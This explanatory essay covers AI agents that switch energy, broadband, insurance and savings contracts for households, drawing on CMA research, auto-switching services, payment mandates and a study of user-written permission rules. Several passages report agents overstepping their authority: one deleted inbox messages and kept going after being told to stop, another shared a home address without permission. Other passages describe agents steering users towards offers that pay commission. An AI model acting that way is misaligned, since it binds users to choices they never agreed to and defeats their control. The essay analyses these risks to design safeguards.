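# How AI agents should act when switching contracts and services for users

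## What it means to hand a contract switch to someone else

A switching agent is software that looks for, chooses or carries out a change of contract or provider for a user. The contracts are mostly ones that a household keeps for years without much thought, such as gas and electricity, broadband, home and car insurance, and savings accounts. Households were handing parts of this work to companies well before language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could do any of it. Much of what we know about how such delegation goes wrong comes from experience with those companies.

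### Why inattention costs money

Many household contracts continue until the customer ends them. An insurance policy often renews automatically. When a fixed-price energy deal ends, the household moves to the supplier's default tariff. A savings account pays whatever rate the bank sets after the introductory rate expires. Providers have to offer low prices to attract people who are comparing rivals, but they can charge more to existing customers who never look elsewhere. The profitable course is to sell cheaply to new customers and earn the money back from those who stay.

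The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) measured the effect in household energy. *Modernising the Energy Market* (2016), its overview of a two-year investigation, reported that around 70% of the six largest suppliers' customers were paying the standard variable tariff, the default for anyone who has not made an active choice. Customers without prepayment meters who bought both gas and electricity on that tariff could have saved an average of about £330 a year in mid-2015 by changing supplier. The tariffs that suppliers used to win new customers had followed costs quite closely, while the gap between the default tariff and costs had kept widening.

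The CMA estimated that households together overpaid by an average of £1.4bn a year between 2012 and 2015, compared with what they would have paid in a well-functioning market. That figure covers every household, including those that shopped around. Most of it was probably not profit, since the CMA estimated excess profits of about £650m a year for 2012 to 2014 and inferred that inefficiency accounted for a large part of the rest. The figure also depends on what one thinks a well-functioning market would look like, and the suppliers contested it. The CMA's provisional figure was £1.7bn, which it lowered after the large suppliers lobbied against it, according to *CMA final remedies*, a note the law firm Addleshaw Goddard wrote a week after the 2016 report.

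The CMA rejected another objection from suppliers, that so many customers might pass up a £330 saving because they like their supplier or don't care much about the money. If that were true, a delegate that switched them would not be helping them. But cheaper fixed tariffs were available without exit fees, the cheapest suppliers showed no sign of giving worse service, and people on low incomes, to whom the saving should matter most, were far less likely to have shopped around than people on high incomes. In the CMA's survey of 7,000 customers, 34% had never considered switching. The CMA's explanation was that energy keeps arriving whether or not the customer has signed anything, so nothing prompts a decision, and that many people expected switching to be too much hassle. The main reason to have a delegate is that it can prompt the decision and take on the hassle.

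### The steps of a switch

A switch looks like a single act from outside. Whoever carries it out has to get through eight steps:

1. Authority. The user tells the delegate what it may do. This permission, together with its limits and the way to withdraw it, is the mandate.
2. Data. The delegate collects what it needs to price an alternative, such as the current tariff, a year's energy use, the contract's end date and any exit fee. For insurance it also needs the claims history.
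3. Search. It gathers the offers open to this particular household.
4. Choice. It works out what each offer would cost and picks one, weighing price against the length of the contract and whatever else the user cares about.
5. Approval. The user agrees to this particular switch, unless the mandate lets the delegate go ahead without asking.
6. Application. The delegate sends personal and payment details to the new provider and enters a contract in the user's name.
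7. Cancellation of the old contract. In British household energy the new supplier arranges this. With an insurance policy that renews by itself, someone has to stop the renewal or the household pays twice.
8. Follow-up. Someone checks the first bill against the quote, recovers any credit left with the old provider and notes when the new deal ends. Things do go wrong here: Ofgem's *Switch your home energy supplier*, the British energy regulator's guide for customers, covers compensation for switching problems and what to do when a supplier goes out of business.

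A mistake made before approval does little harm as long as the delegate keeps the user's data safe, because the delegate can run the search again. From the application onwards, a mistake can leave the user with an exit fee, a lost discount or an uninsured car.

### Three earlier delegates

An auto-switching service repeatedly moves customers to new contracts under one standing permission. The customer signs up once, gives details of their home and energy use, and states a few preferences, such as renewable electricity. The company then checks the market periodically and applies for a new tariff when it finds a large enough saving. Some services charge the customer a fee, while others take a commission from the new provider. Of the older delegates, this one comes closest to what people now expect of an AI agent, because it makes the switches itself and continues to do so after the customer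 has stopped paying attention.

A price-comparison site asks for the customer's details, ranks the offers it holds and usually earns a commission when someone accepts one. Some sites also pass the application to the provider, but the customer still chooses the offer and has to come back next year to do it again. The commission can affect which offers appear. Addleshaw Goddard noted that the CMA's final remedies dropped an earlier requirement for energy comparison sites to cover the whole market, so a site need show only the tariffs of suppliers that pay it. A customer who sees only those tariffs cannot tell how much better the deals from other suppliers might be.

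Robo-advisers do comparable work with investments. These automated services ask clients about their goals, time horizon and tolerance for losses, then recommend a portfolio, typically of low-cost funds. Many also manage the money, buying and selling to keep the portfolio in line with the plan without asking the client about each trade. The client normally pays a yearly percentage of the sum invested, but the firm may also earn money from the funds it selects or from cash it holds for the client.

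### The principal-agent problem

All three businesses run into what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who wants something done, and the agent is whoever does it for them. ("Agent" here is the economic term and doesn't specifically mean an AI agent.) The agent knows more than the principal. For example, an energy broker has seen the whole list of tariffs, while the household has seen only one recommendation. The agent may also be paid by someone else. Either condition alone is fairly harmless. An agent that earns only when the customer saves has good reason to use its knowledge well, and a customer who could see every tariff and commission could discount the advice accordingly. When both conditions hold, the advice may be biased, and the customer can't see the tariffs and commissions that would reveal it.

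Suppose a household on the default tariff could save £330 a year with the cheapest supplier. Its delegate moves it to a different supplier, which saves the household £290 and earns the delegate £50. The household compares the new bill with the old one and is pleased. But it has missed out on another £40, which is its regret, meaning how much worse the chosen contract is than the best one available. Neither bill shows this loss, so to discover it the household would have to repeat the search it had delegated.

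When an AI agent handles the switch, the money goes to the company that runs the software. The company's interest can still influence the recommendation through its instructions to the model, the model's training, or its choice of which offers the model sees.

### Error, disloyalty and acting beyond authority

A delegate can fail its user by making a mistake, by serving someone else's interests, or by doing something the user never permitted. The CMA treats all three as risks in its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (9 March 2026). They need to be considered separately because their remedies differ.

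The familiar risk is error, where the delegate tries to serve the user but gets something wrong. For example, it might treat a summer quarter's gas use as typical of the year and pick a tariff that turns out to be expensive in January. The CMA points out that even a faithful agent can make errors, and that language models sometimes fabricate information. Better data and more testing help reduce these errors.

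A delegate is disloyal when it puts another party's interest ahead of the user's. The CMA worries that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". In this market, disloyalty usually takes the form of steering, which means moving a user towards an option because it pays the intermediary more. Making the agent's calculations more accurate doesn't prevent steering and might make it more effective. In the CMA's view, UK consumer law already covers steering, because a business is as responsible for its AI systems as it is for its staff and is likely to be in breach if its agent steers or misleads people to their economic harm.

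An agent exceeds its authority when it does something the user didn't authorize, even if the result is good. Suppose a user allows an agent to change their energy supplier, and it also moves their broadband to a cheaper deal with a two-year term. The agent may have calculated the savings correctly, and perhaps nobody earned a commission. A test based only on savings would give the agent a perfect score, even though the user is bound to a contract they never agreed to.

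It is often impossible to tell error from disloyalty in a single bad switch. The difference shows over many switches, because honest mistakes should favour no particular supplier, while steering tends to favour whoever pays the delegate. One kind of failure can also lead to another. For example, a delegate that earns a commission on every switch has a motive to stretch its mandate and switch too often.

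### Consumer agents in December 2026

When the CMA published its paper in March 2026, consumers mostly encountered AI agents as customer-service assistants or as early shopping tools that searched, compared options and took simple steps once the user confirmed, but this was no longer the case by September.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. According to the launch announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for its user. The company lists "lowering a bill" among the tasks it is good for. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and the user can read a full record of the agent's past and planned actions. Most uses are free, and Meta intends to fund the service by taking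 a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent within a month and a half, according to a company figure in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. At first only people on the more expensive plans could use dots. On 2 December, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription and began opening them to users in the UK, Switzerland and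 the European Economic Area. Plus users in the US also gained Wallet, which completes purchases once the user approves them. A British household can therefore now subscribe to a general-purpose agent that can sign in to websites on its behalf, in principle including its energy supplier's.

People report using these agents for more modest tasks. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, told NPR that Muse had phoned to cancel one subscription and negotiate another down, saving about $500 a year. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026), a San Francisco user of a smaller agent called Fo had it book an appointment with her electric company, which she estimated saved her 40 minutes and several calls. A Platformer journalist's dot helped complete a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease and checking budget papers. *Les agents IA qui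 négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* (Loupia, 2026) described American agents that search bank statements for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions and then haggle with customer services.

These are anecdotes, and such articles are most likely to feature people whose agent saved them money. But they do show software gathering data, filling in forms and cancelling contracts for ordinary customers. None describes an agent that moved a household from one energy, broadband or insurance provider to another. Haggling with the existing provider is easier because the agent doesn't have to search the market or apply to a new company.

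Agents can exceed their authority. One user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. The American bank Wells Fargo has changed its terms so that customers who give an AI agent their login details are solely responsible for whatever it does, and the bank reserves the right to block such tools. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that only 31% of respondents to a *Vogue Business* survey would let an agent shop for them, even one that understood their taste. The survey covered fashion and beauty, which some people enjoy buying. Few enjoy buying home insurance, so they may be less reluctant to delegate that.

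The complete switching agent is so far only a proposal. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* ends with an illustrative case study of a service that manages a customer's shopping, subscriptions and everyday finances. Its agent tracks spending, searches automatically for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, switches providers within limits the customer has set, and alerts the customer before any high-impact or irreversible decision. The CMA warns that the agent could search only part of the market without disclosing this, make a switch that does not reflect the customer's preferences, or recommend a deal because of a hidden incentive. It suggests disclosing incentives and limitations, requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, keeping audit logs, and making liability clear if the agent goes outside its instructions.

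The CMA regards anything close to a fully autonomous household agent as highly uncertain. Such an agent would need access to data that providers now hold in different formats, and a reliable way to prove that it may act for someone. The CMA also warns of lock-in, since customers may find it hard to change agents if they cannot take the old agent's memory and preferences with them. The case study gives switching providers as an example of an "approved action", but does not make clear whether the customer approves each switch or gives a single permission at the start.

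## What the user authorises, and how auto-switching services have used that authority

The CMA's case study left open whether a customer would approve every switch or give a single permission at the start. Auto-switching services had to decide this before signing anyone up, and they typically chose notice with veto. The customer gives broad permission once, and the company then announces each switch and goes ahead unless the customer objects by a deadline. The alternative is confirmation, where the company makes a switch only after the customer explicitly approves it.

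### From sign-up to switch

The biggest British service was Look After My Bills, which had around 200,000 members when the consumer group Which? examined the market (Ingrams, *Is energy auto-switching right for you?*, 2020). New customers entered their postcode, supplier, tariff and yearly energy use, and the site proposed a single tariff instead of a list, according to Money To The Masses' *Look After My Bills Review* (2022). To accept it, they filled in their bank details and legally authorised the company to manage switches for them. The company promised that signing up would take two minutes, during which customers agreed to the proposed tariff and to an open-ended series of later contracts they had not seen.

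Customers can state a few preferences. Look After My Bills' *Frequently asked questions* says they can ask for renewable electricity only and should mention if they receive the Warm Home Discount, a reduction for poorer households that some suppliers don't offer. Other services asked for more preferences. Switchcraft let customers stay with the six largest suppliers, and Switchd let them set the minimum saving for a switch. Weflip had customers choose the first tariff so that it could learn what mattered to them, then chose the later ones itself.

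If a customer ticks "I don't know" when asked about their tariff at sign-up, Look After My Bills assumes they are on the standard one, which they can leave at any time. The company warns that it may then switch them too early, leaving them with an exit fee. It treats the customer's answer as permission to switch, although it could wait until someone has checked the bill.

Firms that deal with suppliers for a customer often rely on a letter of authority, which shows the supplier that the customer has agreed to let them act. *Letter of Authority Explained*, from the small British switching firm Smarta, describes a letter that lets the firm obtain account information and pursue a switch, but not move money or sign a contract. The customer must see and confirm the deal before any switch happens. An auto-switching service also needs authority to enter the contract, which a letter like this doesn't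 give. Someone who signs a form headed "authority to switch" could be agreeing to either kind of authority.

After the first switch, the service keeps searching for better deals. Switchd checked the market daily, and Flipper, a subscription service, checked every quarter. But Ingrams found that most services moved a customer only once every six to twelve months and looked for a saving of at least £50 a year. The timing for fixed deals depends on a rule that bans suppliers from charging exit fees in the last 49 days of a contract, so Look After My Bills starts looking at about that point.

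Switchcraft promises in *We've helped people save millions on their bills* to email customers 14 days before it starts a switch, and to send a second email and a text message when the switch starts. A customer who doesn't want the new supplier replies "no". The company gives two different deadlines for changing one's mind after that, five working days in one answer and a 14-day cooling-off period in another. The notice email from Look After My Bills gives the new supplier's name, the unit rate, the standing charge and the expected cost. Customers can use these details to check whether the new tariff is better than their old one, but not whether another tariff would have been better still.

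Withdrawing the permission takes more effort than giving it. Customers of Look After My Bills have to send an email with their full name, address, date of birth and reason for leaving. This ends the service but not the energy contract it arranged, which they have to cancel separately within the cooling-off period. The permission can also pass to another company. When Look After My Bills took over Weflip's customers, it emailed them a button to accept the move and another to cancel their auto-switching, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Weflip customers.

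### Commission or subscription

Look After My Bills is free to customers because suppliers pay it a commission, and it switches people only to suppliers that pay. The commission is the same whichever supplier it picks, so it has no reason to prefer one paying supplier to another. But it earns nothing from moving a customer to a cheaper supplier that doesn't pay, or from leaving the customer where they are. This creates a risk of bias, although Money To The Masses concluded from the equal commissions that there was none.

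Flipper charged customers an annual fee instead of taking commission from suppliers. The fee was £25 in 2017, according to Kubiak (2017), in *Pay upfront energy switching site Flipper enters administration*, and £30 by 2020. Flipper said it had no commercial relationship with any supplier and could therefore use tariffs that never appeared on comparison sites. Switchd's free service used only suppliers that paid commission, while its paid packages started at £1.99 a month, so independence from commission cost the customer about £24 a year. Abroad, Energy Ogre in Texas charges a monthly membership fee, and Wechselpilot in Germany has taken a share of the saving. Taking a share rewards the service for finding a better deal, but also gives it a motive to exaggerate what the customer would otherwise have paid.

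Most people preferred not to pay. Flipper had 30,000 customers in early 2020, against the 200,000 at Look After My Bills.

Ingrams reported the best independent test. In December 2019 Which? obtained quotes from Look After My Bills, Switchcraft and Weflip for three customers in different parts of the country, with high, medium and low energy use, and compared them with every tariff on sale. At least 18 tariffs were cheaper than anything the three services offered the medium user, and at least 22 were cheaper than anything they offered the high user. One service recommended a tariff to the low user that cost £216 a year more than the cheapest available, when 40 cheaper ones were on sale. The five biggest comparison sites were more likely to find these customers the cheapest deal.

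The Which? test covered only three customers on one date, and Which? runs a rival comparison service. The test also didn't include a subscription service, so we don't know whether Flipper's fee bought a better result. The auto-switching companies would reply that they may have rejected the cheapest tariff on purpose, because they exclude suppliers with poor customer service. That policy is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the results, because one of the companies recommended a supplier with known service problems to the low-usage customer.

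Look After My Bills advertised an average saving of £253, compared with what customers would pay by doing nothing, which usually means rolling onto the standard tariff. Which? calculated the £216 loss by comparing the new tariff with the best deal available. A customer could therefore pay £253 less than by doing nothing but £216 more than on the best deal, and would hear only about the saving.

Customers seem to have been fairly happy. Money To The Masses counted over 29,000 Trustpilot reviews of Look After My Bills, of which 84% rated it excellent and 9% bad, with complaints about poor communication and errors during switches. In a Which? survey, 69% of people who had used an auto-switching service found the process easy, compared with 87% for comparison sites. This is surprising for a service meant to save effort, although Ingrams suggests that people weren't used to it yet.

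### When the suppliers failed

In the second half of 2021, wholesale energy prices rose so fast that many small suppliers could no longer cover the cost of the cheap tariffs they had sold. Twenty-eight firms collapsed that year, and four million households lost their supplier between August and December, according to Citizens Advice's *Energy Market Meltdown*. The households kept their gas and electricity because Ofgem moves a failed company's customers to a "supplier of last resort".

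Flipper closed in September 2021. It had already gone into administration in June 2017, before the water company Wessex Water bought it. The trade paper Utility Week reported that supplier failures had affected 18,000 of Flipper's customers, which was more than half if its membership had stayed near 30,000. The company also said that the low-cost tariffs it depended on had disappeared.

Searching for the lowest price tends to lead to suppliers that charge too little to survive. Switchcraft had told Which? that it avoided suppliers that weren't financially sound, yet its published list of past partners includes Avro Energy, Green and Igloo Energy, all of which failed in September 2021. Citizens Advice blamed Ofgem for letting unfit companies trade, and a switching company sees less of a supplier's accounts than the regulator does, so it would be harsh to call Switchcraft careless. But the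 failures suggest that Switchcraft had no good way to keep its promise to avoid unsound suppliers.

The commission-funded services survived but had few deals to offer. Look After My Bills had paused automatic switching for this reason by July 2022, and Switchcraft reports that competitive offers were still scarce in 2023. During a pause, the customer's permission stays in place but the service doesn't act on it. Someone who signed up in 2019 and stopped thinking about energy could easily have assumed in 2022 that the company was still switching them to better deals.

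### Switching without permission

From the 1980s, American households chose a long-distance telephone company separately from their local one. To take on a customer, the long-distance company sent a change order to the local company, which carried it out without checking with the household. Some long-distance companies sent orders for people who had never agreed, a practice that became known as slamming. Others got signatures by hiding the authorisation in the small print of prize-draw forms.

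The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, responded by requiring proof of the customer's consent. Before submitting a change order, a company must have the customer's signed letter, an electronic authorisation from the customer, or a confirmation taken by an independent third party. The letter must be a separate document that only authorises the change, which rules out the prize-draw form. The third-party verifier must have no financial incentive to confirm the sale and must work in a different place from the sales staff. The salesperson must leave the call once the verifier is on the line. The FCC also took the profit out of slamming. A slammed household owes nothing for the first 30 days. If it has already paid, the offending company must pay 150% of the charges to the household's original company, which refunds half of what the household paid.

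Some of these rules would make auto-switching impossible. A signed letter is generally good for only 60 days, so it can't serve as a standing permission for years. The letter also can't tell people that they have to act to keep their present company, but notice with veto requires a reply from any customer who wants to stay. Only the earlier permission distinguishes an auto-switching service from a slammer that sends a polite warning, and that difference is small if the customer has forgotten the permission or never understood how far it went.

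### What a mandate should contain

A mandate for an AI agent therefore has to cover more than a two-minute sign-up does. It should list the contracts the agent may change, set limits on price and length, name any providers the user rules out, and specify which data the agent may read and pass on. It should have an end date and be easy to withdraw. It also has to state whether the agent may treat the user's silence as consent.

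Researchers have particularly neglected how users withdraw permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems for controlling what agents may do, and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did let users do this.

The Marlows are an invented household in Leeds, two adults and a teenager. They have gas and electricity from one supplier, a broadband contract, home insurance and a savings account. They don't mind who supplies their energy, but both adults work from home and would like a say about the broadband. Their mandate might read:

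1. You may switch our gas and electricity. You may look for broadband deals and fill in an application, but don't send it until one of us has approved it. Leave our insurance, savings and everything else alone.
2. Switch our energy only if we would save at least £60 over the next twelve months, after exit fees and anything your company charges us.
3. Don't sign an energy contract longer than 12 months or a broadband contract longer than 18.
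4. Never use Corvid Energy, which took five months to refund us. Include suppliers that pay no commission, and tell us if there are any you couldn't check.
5. You may read our energy and broadband accounts and our meter data. You may give a new provider our address and direct debit details once a switch is going ahead. Don't read our other emails or our bank transactions.
6. Email and text both of us 14 days before an energy switch. Tell us the new tariff, the saving and the cheapest tariff you rejected. If neither of us objects, go ahead. If a message fails to arrive, don't. For broadband, silence always means no.
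7. If you find nothing worth switching to for six months, tell us that you are still looking.
8. This permission ends on 31 December 2027. It doesn't renew itself, and your company can't transfer it to another.
9. Either of us can end it by replying "stop" to any message. Then cancel any switch that is still in its cooling-off period, and tell us about any that isn't.

Most of these terms address problems that arose, or could have arisen, at the auto-switching services. Disclosing the cheapest rejected tariff, as the sixth term requires, would have revealed the £216 gap. The seventh term addresses the silent pause of 2022. The Marlows' decision to treat silence as consent for energy is the most debatable part, and another family could reasonably refuse it.

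An agent can ignore a written mandate. A safety researcher at Meta told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it still began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Something outside the language model has to check what the agent does.

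### Signed mandates and approval at the checkout

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, gives that job to the seller and the payment companies. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts a mandate and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. The trusted surface shows the mandate to the user and collects a digital signature. If the user is present for the purchase, they sign the finished order. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate, which sets limits. The agent later finds an offer, signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order with its own cryptographic key, and sends both mandates. The merchant checks the order against the limits, and the company that holds the user's card details checks the payment. If either finds a breach, it must return an error instead of going ahead.

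Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, users can restrict who receives the money, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and the number of repeat payments. In the worked example, the user lets the agent pay one named merchant up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour.

This suits shopping better than switching. The Marlows might pay nothing on the day they change energy supplier, but commit to a year of direct debits that vary with how much gas they use. A cap on the payment wouldn't prevent a contract that was too long. The payment mandate has a list of allowed payees but no list of forbidden ones, so the Marlows would have to name every supplier except Corvid and keep the list up to date. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as a maximum contract length, if they define exactly how software should check it. The expiry date is a harder problem, because AP2 recommends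 the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and watching a household's contracts takes a year or more.

These checks also cannot detect disloyalty. In the earlier example, the delegate passed over a cheaper tariff for one that earned it £50. Both tariffs would fall within any sensible limits, so the merchant and the payment company would approve either.

ChatGPT Wallet instead requires the user's approval at the end. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network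 then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real one, and OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed.

Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase, so a wrong purchase goes through only if both the agent and the user make a mistake. This is a real advantage over an open mandate, but it comes with an equally real drawback for contracts. Households lose money on contracts because they don't pay attention to them, and an approval request doesn't help a household that ignores it. Still, requiring approval fits what people currently say they want. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

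The two designs may soon converge. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, which would amount to an open mandate. Under either design, the agent needs the seller's cooperation. Constantin reports that Amazon already stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. An energy supplier that makes its money from customers who never switch would have even more reason to block agents.

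### Why people's own rules protected them less

In a study of 113 US residents who didn't work in software, Yan found that people were less well protected when they wrote their own rules than when they had to approve one action after another.

All participants supervised the same agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model approved eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

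People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, those with automatic review blocked 54%, and those who had written rules blocked 40%. After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writers and those with automatic review was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

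The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so the agent came back to them during the day, and they usually agreed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among the people who decided on everything.

Part of that difference could come from selection, since the people who most disliked an action may have banned it beforehand and never seen the request. But selection can't explain why rule-writers let more actions through overall, because actions stopped by a "never" rule count as blocked. Yan's experiment can't establish the cause, but my guess is that having written rules made people feel that someone had already screened the request.

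 It is only a guess, and other explanations would fit the data equally well.

The rule about private information is the clearest missed opportunity. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known what would happen that day, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice. They also felt as much in control as everyone else.

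The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own bank account. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random.

The Marlows' mandate improves on these four rules only in places. With "No energy contract longer than 12 months", they have made the decision in advance. But their broadband term is an "ask" rule, and on this evidence they may well approve whatever the agent proposes. Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on things like the amount or the recipient, could make it easier for people to commit themselves, but didn't test this.

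Numerical limits are also easier to enforce than categories. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" can apply to all of them. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Ordinary code can check a 24-month contract against a 12-month limit without making that kind of mistake, provided it has the right contract length.

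An agent could instead learn a user's limits from their answers. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge whether an agent should buy an item automatically, confirm first or not buy it. Given 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple program predicted the rest with a median accuracy of 79%. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels, so answers about energy might be a poor guide to broadband. An error rate of about one in five is too high for signing contracts, but such a program could propose rules for the user to accept or reject.

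### When an agent goes beyond its authority

No mandate covers everything. Suppose the cheapest energy tariff requires a smart meter, and the Marlows' mandate doesn't mention meters. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how the law has long handled this problem with human agents. An agent may do what the principal has spelled out, and also has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. That authority clearly covers sending the new supplier a meter reading, but it probably doesn't cover agreeing to let an engineer replace the meter, so the agent should ask the Marlows first.

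A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the loss. In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, and the agent spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it. The prospect of paying helps keep human agents within their limits. Software has no money and can't be sued, so the loss has to fall on the user, the company that runs the agent or the provider it deals with.

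Suppose the Marlows' agent signs them up for 24 months of broadband without asking. The application's details are correct, and the broadband company has no reason to doubt it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an agent's unauthorised act if the principal's own conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had permission. Courts have yet to decide whether giving an AI agent one's account details counts as such conduct. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for legislation, has written model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. They start from a similar position, treating what the assistant does as the consumer's act. This protects providers, who can't see what a customer has authorised, but leaves the consumer to recover any loss from the company behind the assistant.

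In Britain the Marlows would have a reasonable case against that company. Malloch and Rust (2026) point out in *Custobots and consumer law* that the CMA's starting point is that consumer law applies whether a person or a bot makes the decision. The family's written mandate would show that the agent had no permission to send the application. Without one, the two sides would have to argue about what the family meant by "find us something cheaper". AP2's signed mandates and receipts are meant to be evidence in such disputes, but the protocol leaves it to others to decide how to resolve them.

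Payment companies haven't settled the matter either. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing as an unresolved question, and the Wells Fargo terms described earlier assign that loss to the customer. For now, the Marlows' best protection is the 14-day cooling-off period, which lets them cancel the broadband contract without proving anything about the agent's authority. But they have to notice the contract in time, and they use an agent because they don't keep an eye on their contracts.

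## Finding the alternatives and working out what each would cost

The Marlows' mandate lets their agent switch their energy contract only if doing so would save them at least £60 over the next twelve months. To check this, the agent has to find the offers open to them and work out what each would cost, including the cost of leaving their current contract.

### First-year cost and regret

For an electricity contract, the calculation is:

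First-year cost = (annual usage × unit price) + (daily standing charge × 365) + other fees − bonuses + exit fee on the old contract

Usage is in kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on an energy bill. The standing charge is the daily amount a household owes regardless of how much energy it uses. "Other fees" includes anything the switching service charges. The exit fee is zero for a household that keeps its current contract.

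The Marlows use 3,000 kWh of electricity a year. They pay 28p per kWh and 50p a day for it, which comes to £1,022.50 a year. Leaving their contract early would cost £50. Their agent finds two offers. Offer A charges 24p per kWh and 55p a day, or £920.75 a year. Offer B charges 25p per kWh and 50p a day, or £932.50 a year. Neither offer has a bonus or any other fee.

| Option | Electricity | Standing charge | Exit fee | First-year cost | Gain over staying | Regret |
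|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | £840.00 | £182.50 | £0 | £1,022.50 | £0 | £51.75 |
| Offer A | £720.00 | £200.75 | £50 | £970.75 | £51.75 | £0 |
| Offer B | £750.00 | £182.50 | £50 | £982.50 | £40.00 | £11.75 |

The regret column compares each option with Offer A, the cheapest of the three.

The agent has to include the household's current contract in the comparison, because even the cheapest new tariff may be worse. If the Marlows' exit fee were £110, Offer A would still be the cheapest new tariff, but switching to it would cost them £8.25 more than staying.

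With the £50 fee, the agent should leave the contract alone for now, because neither gain reaches £60. If the contract's last 49 days, when no fee applies, begin in 60 days and Offer A is still on sale, switching then would save the Marlows about £85 over the same twelve months. Assuming they use electricity evenly through the year, waiting for the fee to lapse saves more than paying it to switch now if the wait is shorter than about 179 days, though Offer A could be withdrawn in the meantime.

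### What can change the ranking

Offer A has the lower unit price and the higher standing charge, so it suits households that use more. Below 1,825 kWh a year, B is cheaper than A, and below about 1,667 kWh, staying is cheapest. The Marlows' usage would have to fall by almost 40% before B became cheaper than A, so the agent can be fairly sure of the ranking. It can be much less sure whether to switch at all, because if the family used 7% more than forecast, A's saving would pass £60 and the mandate would allow the switch.

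A full year of meter readings is the best starting point, but the agent also has to ask about changes that could make past use a poor guide, such as the teenager leaving home soon or the family having ordered an electric car. *Customising Electricity Contracts at Scale with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable way to divide the work, in which a language model talks to the customer and calls separate functions that apply fixed rules. The Marlows' agent could likewise ask about the car in conversation and use ordinary code to calculate the costs.

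To price a time-of-use tariff, which charges less when demand on the grid is low, the agent needs to know when a household uses electricity as well as how much it uses in a year. These tariffs require a smart meter, and 250,000 British households moved to a time-of-use tariff between 2024 and 2025, according to LCP Delta, an energy consultancy. Suppose the Marlows could pay 15p per kWh overnight and 30p at other times, with a standing charge of 50p a day. If they used 25% of their electricity overnight, they would pay £970 a year before the exit fee, about £49 more than with Offer A. At 45% they would pay £880, about £41 less. The two tariffs cost the same at roughly 36%. Both adults work from home, so their overnight share may well be low, but the agent needs half-hourly readings to find out. It also shouldn't assume they will start running the dishwasher at midnight unless they have said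 they would.

Some prices change after the customer has signed up. In March 2026 the bank Cahoot paid 5% on savings of up to £3,000 for twelve months, after which the money moved to an account paying 1%. On £3,000, that is £150 of interest in the first year and about £30 in the second. An account paying a steady 3.75% would earn only £112.50 in the first year, but at least £225 over two years, compared with about £180 from Cahoot. An agent can safely choose the Cahoot account only if it will still be monitoring it a year later, so that the money can be moved when the rate drops.

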